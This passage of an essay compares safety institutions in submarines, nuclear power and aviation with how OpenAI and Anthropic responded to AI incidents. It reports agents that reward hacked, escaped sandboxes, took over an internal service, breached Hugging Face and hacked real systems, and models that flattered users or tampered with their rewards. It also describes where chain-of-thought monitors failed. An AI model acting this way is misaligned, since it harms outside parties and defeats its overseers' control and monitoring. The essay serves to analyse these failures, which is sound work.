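Such patterns are easy to find in a long list of failures. Suppose notable bridge failures happen at random, once every five years on average. Someone who starts in 1847 and looks for a failure within three years of 1877, 1907, 1937 and 1967 has a 70 per cent chance of finding one near any given date, and a 24 per cent chance of finding one near all four. The chance is higher if they can choose the starting bridge and the length of the gap.

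Engineers may well become overconfident about a familiar type of bridge even if the 30-year period is a coincidence. Researchers could test for this overconfidence by comparing the failure rates of the longest or most slender bridges of each type with those of more ordinary ones built at the same time.

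## Keeping lessons in force across years and organisations

A submarine, a reactor or an airliner can stay in service for 30 years, the length of Petroski's professional generation, so the people who maintain an old one may have been children when the accident behind a safety rule happened. The US Navy, the American nuclear power industry and civil aviation have all built institutions to pass on the lessons of such accidents. All three have good safety records but have also had failures that exposed weak points in those institutions.

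### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, that salt spray shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that the testing didn't delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, so if the rest were no better, the submarine sailed with more than 400 bad joints.

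The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was responsible for its technical requirements, told Congress that its only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to get her back to the surface if water comes in (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy draws a boundary around everything needed to keep water out and to resurface, and certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside it.

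The Navy won't certify a part without *objective quality evidence*, its term for records such as weld forms and pressure tests, signed by the worker. This applies no matter who did the work or how well. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later opens a system inside the boundary has to start a new record, which the people who authorise, perform and certify the work all sign.

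A programme manager looks after each submarine's cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the standards and approves any exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. The manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying officer with the other two in the room, and any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. For the shuttle's boosters, by contrast, the same manager imposed the launch constraint and waived it.

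SUBSAFE auditors check a sample of each submarine's records and equipment, and periodically examine the shipyards, the contractors and the Navy's headquarters. After the 2010 blowout, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied SUBSAFE as a possible model. It found that people treat these audits more as a chance to learn than as exams.

Staff also attend annual training on Thresher. They watch a video, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. The recording gives newcomers some of the history that a written rule leaves out.

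Attention faded anyway, and in the mid-1980s, more than 20 years after Thresher, reviewers found that people had begun to see SUBSAFE's standards as goals rather than requirements. The reviewers attributed this to complacency after past success. The Navy found the problem without losing a submarine. It had ordered an evaluation of the programme in 1984 and set up the independent safety office in September 1985, before the loss of Challenger gave the work more urgency.

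Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats, so a fairer comparison might start in 1945. From then until 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every six years. At that rate, the chance of no losses between Scorpion and Sullivan's testimony would have been about 1 in 340. Submarines almost certainly became safer, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE rather than from better designs and training in the same period.

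Two later cases show the limits of SUBSAFE. In 2012, a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have cost too much. SUBSAFE doesn't cover fire, which falls under another programme. More worryingly, a metallurgist at a Tacoma foundry admitted in 2021 that she had falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls, a fraud that had gone on for decades. Auditors can't detect this kind of fraud by reading the forged records, so someone also has to retest some of the steel.

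NASA tried to learn from SUBSAFE. According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a NASA team studied the programme from July to December 2002. Forty Navy staff were visiting Kennedy Space Center in the week that Columbia launched from there on its last flight. That was too soon for NASA to have changed much, so the loss of Columbia is weak evidence about whether another organisation can copy SUBSAFE. The following May, the Navy's reactor branch held a training seminar for 45 senior NASA managers on the decision to launch Challenger.

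### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential inquiry told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends a team of about 20 people to every site every two years. When the National Commission described these teams in 2011, about a third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies just for that visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watch crews at work and in the simulator. If they find something that others should know, INPO posts it on a private website with the plant's name removed.

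INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. Once a year its president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and reads out all the grades. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Companies pay the industry's own insurer less for plants with better grades, and the insurer would probably withdraw cover from a company that left INPO.

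Nuclear companies had previously behaved like "independent baronies", according to a description quoted by the National Commission. They began to cooperate because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Most American electricity companies also had regional monopolies at the time, so they gave up little by sharing what they knew.

INPO faced a serious test at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where inspectors found widespread safety problems from 1984 onwards, including staff asleep on the job. The company's answers didn't satisfy INPO, but INPO had no legal power to close the plant. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had that power and ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

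World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports the improvements that INPO's president described to the oil spill commission. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced 91 per cent and typically had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Stricter regulation and better equipment probably contributed too. These figures also measure how smoothly a plant runs, so they may not reveal serious damage, such as a hole in the reactor.

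### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had just machined a cracked nozzle in the reactor's lid when they saw it tip. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and acid from a leak had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel beside the nozzle. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold in the pressure, was still doing so. Congress's audit office, GAO (2004), called this the nuclear industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

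Plants had reported acid damage for more than 30 years, and a French reactor had developed a cracked nozzle in 1991. Davis-Besse had its own warning in 1998, when acid completely dissolved one nut on a valve and most of another. According to the regulator's review, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the plant trained managers and technical staff and tested them on the fact that red or brown deposits mean corroding steel. But the plant restarted in 2000 with deposits still on its reactor lid, and in May 2001 one of its engineers presented the lessons from the valve at an industry workshop.

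The training had missed some of the people who cleaned the lid in 2000, and others who attended hadn't understood the point about colour. A crew took the cleaning equipment away after one day, and the lid went back on the reactor on schedule. The plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning as thorough because they had read the paperwork but not looked at the lid or the video of it. In 1990, engineers had first proposed cutting access holes for inspection, and managers deferred a later version of the plan at least 11 times. Over ten years, the engineering staff shrank from 218 to 123. In 2000, managers disbanded an independent safety engineering group that had been set up after a 1985 incident, and gave its work to the same quality department.

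The owner, FirstEnergy, gave another reason, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Staff knew that nozzles would crack eventually, but their plant was relatively new and they expected to hear about cracks at other plants first. This is a problem for any scheme that shares experience, because people who know they will hear about other plants' problems may take silence as a sign that their own plant is safe.

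The NRC did no better. It regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and concentrated on other plants. Its on-site inspector learned of the deposits in 2000 but didn't tell his supervisor. In late 2001 the NRC prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of December, then let it run until 16 February.

INPO's part is harder to judge because it keeps its grades confidential. On its two-year schedule, its teams would have visited about three times while the acid was building up, but outsiders can't check what they concluded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and asks whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO later issued principles for a strong safety culture, which the U.S. Senate reprinted in the record of a 2004 hearing. The NRC required better inspections and reports that many plants then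 fitted new lids made with more crack-resistant alloys. The new lids were probably the more durable remedy, because they protect the plant even if nobody remembers what brown deposits mean.

### Confidential reports and independent investigators

Aviation keeps many lessons in its rules, such as those on metal fatigue, but people first have to report the problems. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

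The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the scheme since 1976. Anyone involved in a flight can report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the sender unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a reported mistake some other way, it still won't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided the mistake was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and they have had no other violation in five years.

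Accident investigation is separate too, because the regulator that approved an aircraft's design and inspected its airline may be partly to blame for a crash. A 1974 law made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't make rules, so its investigators have no rules of their own to defend. The FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days but can decline them. Manufacturers and airlines lend the investigators experts, and claimants can't use the Board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

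These safeguards did not prevent the flaws in the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high, but the software used only one sensor at a time. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, so pilots could hardly report a fault in it. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

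On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. They did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the motor, or that a stall warning had sounded for most of the flight. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed, killing 189 people.

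Investigators quickly suspected the sensor, and within ten days the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. Investigators and the FAA had found the problem after the first crash, and the FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft, but it did so only after the second crash and after most other countries had acted.

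That September, the NTSB questioned Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the fault and react correctly. Boeing had not tested pilots with the several simultaneous alarms that a failed sensor caused. The aircraft returned to service in late 2020 with software that compares two sensors.

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The seats beside it were empty, and nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair some rivets and closed it without putting back its four bolts, and Boeing could find no record that anyone had opened it. The Navy's rule on reopening certified work is meant for this kind of job. Boeing had a similar rule, but its workers didn't reliably follow it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective audits as a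 contributing cause. The FAA might have found it harder to criticise its own audits if it had run the investigation.

### Can an organisation be reliable by design?

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley began studying organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would predict, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this work, known as high-reliability theory, into five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in these organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, watch how work is actually done, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight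 deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers diverted all airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor in a ceremony.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on the control of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected high-reliability theory to do well there, since everyone involved badly wanted to avoid an accident, but he found a long series of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

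The extra alarms, intended as a safeguard, created the danger, as Perrow would expect. Sagan also argued that politics hindered learning. Officers protected their careers and units, and secrecy kept commands from learning about each other's near misses, so the organisation often learned the wrong lesson or none. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that any organisation was free of accidents, only that some did much better than expected and deserved study.

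As general theories, the two are hard to test against each other. If a carrier goes ten years without a disaster, high-reliability theorists can credit its habits and their critics can credit luck. If it then has a disaster, the high-reliability theorists can decide it was less reliable than they thought. SUBSAFE and INPO support the modest version of high-reliability theory, that deliberate arrangements can make serious accidents rarer. The failures mostly support Sagan's political argument, because tight schedules, staff cuts and auditors who trusted the paperwork explain more than complexity and speed do. Complexity and speed did matter on the 737 MAX, whose pilots had little time to sort out conflicting alarms, but the acid at Davis-Besse caused damage over years, and the four missing bolts did not involve a complex interaction.

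### What the successes share

The three institutions are famous because they worked, so anything they have in common could be a coincidence. The National Commission describes two failures that are useful for comparison. In 2004, the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies used their own voluntary plan to avoid regulation of their coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

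Each successful body has a narrow job. SUBSAFE covers flooding and recovery, the NTSB investigates without regulating, and INPO may not lobby for nuclear power. This makes it harder for a body to trade safety against its other aims, but some hazards fall into the gaps between bodies, as the fire on USS Miami did.

Each also relies on evidence that somebody outside the team can check. That person has to inspect the object itself, because its records may be false, as at the Tacoma foundry, or missing, as at Boeing. At Davis-Besse, the auditors checked a document instead.

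Someone also needs the authority to stop work and the willingness to use it before a disaster. Any of three people can hold up a submarine's certificate, and they risk little by doing so because refusal is a normal part of the process. The FAA could ground an airliner, but doing so was unusual, public and expensive, and in 2018 it waited. INPO has mostly relied on persuasion, backed by the NRC, whereas no regulator backed the coal companies' plan.

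The last condition is that one firm's failure hurts the others. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that in 1955, a year with 18 crashes, only 20 per cent of the public was willing to fly, so every airline had a reason to want its competitors to be safe. Shared exposure gets firms to join, but it doesn't ensure that each one takes care. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing billions, and that didn't prevent the loss of the door panel. Shared exposure also works less well where firms guard their technology from each other. When the Commission asked about an INPO for oil, ExxonMobil's chief executive raised the variety of his industry's sites and technologies, and a government regulator warned that companies might not let competitors' inspectors see confidential designs. Those who now propose similar bodies for AI face the same difficulty. INPO had an easier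 start because there were few reactor designs, all of them known, and few enough chief executives to fit in one room.

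## How AI developers changed their practices after incidents

No equivalent of INPO inspects AI developers, and no equivalent of the NTSB investigates their failures, so most of what outsiders know about those failures comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of a series of incidents between April 2025 and September 2026. Both companies changed how they work afterwards, but several times the next failure came from an activity that the last reform did not cover.

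### A launch that testers doubted

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive behaviour. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's manner seemed slightly off, but automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the testers' unease was almost the only evidence against launching, and the company went ahead. In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called this the wrong decision. It also thought that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

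Withdrawing the update was single-loop learning. OpenAI then changed its launch rule so that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even when the measured results looked good. This change was double-loop learning in that it gave up the assumption that a model is fit to release if it scores well and users like it. But the new rule applied only to launches, so a model that OpenAI never meant to release would not have to pass it, and a year later such a model caused most of the damage.

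### Eight weeks of warnings

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models for internal use only. The models worked as *agents*, which use tools such as a command line and carry out many steps on their own. OpenAI trained them in *reinforcement learning environments*, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that developers use to train a model by reward. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

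In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that an internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. Responders traced the alarm to the test and to agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the service and it failed. This time the responders found that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down, closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and had a rebuilt version running when testing resumed on 7 July.

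By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after another alarm, and linked the breach to its agents the next day.

The advice of 27 June looks terrible now, but people expect activity in a hacking test to look like hacking. OpenAI does not say how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless that spring, a number that would help outsiders judge how obvious this one was. The failure in July is harder to excuse. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although two groups of their staff had seen it. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

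OpenAI's repair to the service lasted about a day before agents found new routes. Those agents ran on a model that had trained while the old routes were open and had probably learned to look for them. The repair fixed only part of the problem, because a patch to the service couldn't change what the model had learned in training. The modifications made to the Comet after the Elba crash had similarly missed the real cause.

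### What OpenAI decided had gone wrong

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a security incident that it was addressing in partnership with Hugging Face. AI executives demanded more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions about the incident, and that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, five weeks later.

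By then OpenAI's broader explanation included how it trained its models. Its agents had been *reward hacking*, or earning high scores in ways the developers did not intend. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original, copied it and received a full reward. During training, agents also increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward for it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach.

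Unsolved tasks made this worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators thought some of them might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

OpenAI already had software that could have detected the Hugging Face incident. In many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, it monitored the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that these monitors did not run on the tests involved in the incident. The company had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest. It had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure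 everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking requests, but not to go without monitoring, because software that only watches a model does not make it look less capable.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had already used the incident to improve what the monitors detect. An alarm also went off on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but nobody stopped the run.

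### The plan of action

The corrective actions in the technical report cover security, monitoring, training and incident response. For security, OpenAI is moving high-risk work into stronger isolation, with two independent layers of network control, on the principle that any one part may fail. Damage tolerance in aircraft follows a similar principle.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. It will take that computing power every day, even when nothing happens, so it is an obvious target for savings once attention fades. OpenAI is also adding training rewards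 for agents that recognise a broken or impossible task and stop or ask for help.

The most interesting change is that on-call staff are now expected to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed one to stop it. They also don't have to understand what the agents are doing before they act. NASA could have benefited from a similar rule for the Space Shuttle's O-rings. The rule is still only a procedure, and the wording "expected to" leaves some room for exceptions.

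Several of these actions were unfinished when OpenAI published them. Under "Changes made", the company lists tools for shutting down tests quickly, automated security testing and a severity scale for alerts, but it was still developing all three. It was also still working out who could order a pause and who could approve a restart, which is important because testing had resumed on 7 July before the right people knew what had happened.

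In the meantime, OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the breach. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it hardened its systems and tested them by attacking them. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned training runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

### The September recurrence

On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's controls and gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's report, as covered in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The agent's task was to find information about the author of a blog post, and its search tool had returned unrelated results. It eventually sent questions to a public chatbot, which answered that the capital of France is Paris.

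The harm was trivial, but the incident followed a familiar sequence in which a tool didn't work and the agent looked for a way around the restriction. OpenAI had a *safety case* for this run, a reasoned argument that a system is safe to operate. It relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false, but the second seems to have held, since an alert reached a human reviewer.

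The run should then have shut down automatically, but it kept going, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, that was five times the limit. The response was still much faster than in the summer, when about eight weeks passed between when the behaviour was first seen and the decision to stop the tests.

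OpenAI said the agent had done this even though the reward already penalised it correctly, so the training remedy had not been enough either. The company decided not to resume training that model.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a wider pause than the one in August, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems again. In a drill, teams of agents tried to break out of the restricted environments. According to an OpenAI statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until three weeks later.

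The August pause was also meant to allow time for hardening and testing these systems, so at least some of the weaknesses probably survived it. The drill is still the better kind of evidence, because it let OpenAI learn that its corrective actions were incomplete without waiting for a real breach.

### Anthropic stops changing its training tasks

In February 2026, Anthropic had an early warning while training its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the tasks that had produced it (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

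OpenAI's July repair removed only the opportunity for the behaviour, while Anthropic also removed the learned habit by returning to an earlier copy of the model that had never acquired it. People and factories cannot restore an earlier memory in this way. However, the method works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and each day of delay means discarding more training.

It was still single-loop learning, because Anthropic corrected particular tasks but kept the system that had approved them. By spring, teams were producing training environments faster than reviewers could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated monitors flagged. Anthropic also found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its actual reasons, and much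 of their monitoring depends on reading that reasoning.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a common specification for tasks and rewards. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and returned these environments to training only after the faults were fixed. The flagged environments were already in use, so earlier reviews had either approved them or not covered them.

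The rebuilt process still depended on judgement, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. In a hypothetical case where a monitor flags 180 environments and half the flags are correct, a reviewer who judges four in five correctly will approve 18 flawed environments and delay 18 sound ones. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss, which should let fewer flawed environments through but may delay more sound ones. The teams waiting for their environments will notice only the delays. Stricter reviewing also doesn't catch faults that raise no flag, such as a gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons that went undetected for eleven months.

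Anthropic tested its belief that flawed training environments cause dangerous behaviour by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test area, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour, much as water-tank tests showed that the Comet airliner's cabin could fail. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because the test model trained on a high concentration of flawed tasks and another AI model simulated everything it attacked.

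In its spring reform, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their old work. But Anthropic had overlooked its *evaluations*, the tests of what a model can do, especially those that other organisations ran. It monitored some of the riskiest evaluations as they ran, but for most it only checked a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI had left a similar gap, as had the Dutch companies that fixed a problem only where it had occurred.

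### Operational failure or misalignment?

OpenAI's disclosure of an accident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner had built all the tests and told Claude that it had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

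Anthropic said at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Claude had kept writing in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. Under this explanation, the incidents resulted from the partner's mistake, much as SpaceX's failure had been attributed to a weak strut from its supplier. The obvious remedy was to close the connection.

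In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. Its investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from different points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without what came before them, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it acted recklessly.

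The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the partner had closed the connection. But the second explanation leads to further corrective actions, such as training against biased reasoning and testing new models on tasks with no permitted solution. In one simulation of that kind, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

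The July mistake was to treat what the model wrote as a reliable guide to what it believed. Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors have the same weakness. When the company ran them on the old records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A different set of monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the incident reliably. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring too, although its monitors also examine what agents do.

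Anthropic published its first account nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and blames the hurry for both the weak reading and an incomplete search. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigator, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The scan found all four known cases again, but this is only limited evidence that it could find unknown ones.

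Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that the company was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

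### Which assumptions changed

| Change | Assumption behind the old practice | Did the company give it up? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lets doubts about behaviour block a launch, 2025 | A model that scores well and pleases users is fit to release | Yes, for launches |
| Anthropic discards three days of training, February 2026 | Reviewers can keep up with new training tasks | No |
| Anthropic freezes and rechecks its training environments, April 2026 | The same | Yes, but it overlooked evaluations |
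| OpenAI closes the known routes and restarts, July 2026 | Once the service is repaired, the same model is safe to test | No |
| OpenAI extends its monitoring, August 2026 | Internal tests need less watching than coding agents and large training runs | Yes |
| OpenAI adopts the 30-minute rule, August 2026 | A run may continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous | On paper |
| Anthropic withdraws its July reading, September 2026 | A model's stated reasoning shows what it believes | Yes, though some monitors still depend on it |

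These companies revised their assumptions in weeks, whereas aircraft engineers and their regulators often took years. Part of the reason is that a company can change its own rules without persuading an industry, and announcing a new assumption is quicker than working by it. In August, OpenAI wrote that nobody should assume any single control to be fully robust. Its September safety case relied on two controls, as that principle requires, but the second was useful only if somebody acted on the alert. It is therefore unclear whether the principle was OpenAI's theory-in-use, Argyris's term for the assumptions that actually guide an organisation's behaviour.

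The deepest changes mostly followed harm to somebody outside the company. Anthropic's April freeze is the main exception. The company stopped because its reviewers were falling behind and it had found faults in its own training, although nobody had broken into anything. Anthropic thinks the reform may have prevented worse incidents. The experiment with the 80 environments gives this some support, but the company can't observe accidents that didn't happen.

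### How much outsiders have checked

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have". The report also describes the breach as an outlier resulting from a rare combination of events, although it contains evidence that cheating and serious unauthorised communication rose during training. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of those cases may be minor, but such a combination of events was evidently not so rare.

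Most press reports rely on the companies' own publications, so they add little independent evidence. But METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping such models under control, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and published their own report on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI likewise found that many agents already had the right answer and kept attacking because they predicted that the scoring would require more. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped those agents.

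On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The companies Drupsteen studied were weakest at this same step, checking whether a corrective action had worked.

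METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents, the fourth of which came to light during preparations for the investigation. Its agreement lets it read records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension, whereas the NTSB can continue an investigation without the airline's permission.

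## Keeping AI development teams responsive to new risks

AI developers still decide for themselves which failures to investigate, which outsiders to give access and what to publish. Older industries have better arrangements for most of these decisions, but AI development differs from aviation and nuclear power in ways that make some of their lessons harder to apply and others more important.

### What differs from older engineering

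A rule about an airliner's window corners stays useful for decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a safeguard that works on one model may not work on the next. OpenAI, for example, extended its chain-of-thought monitoring in August 2026 and was rolling out a new model, Astra, by early September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

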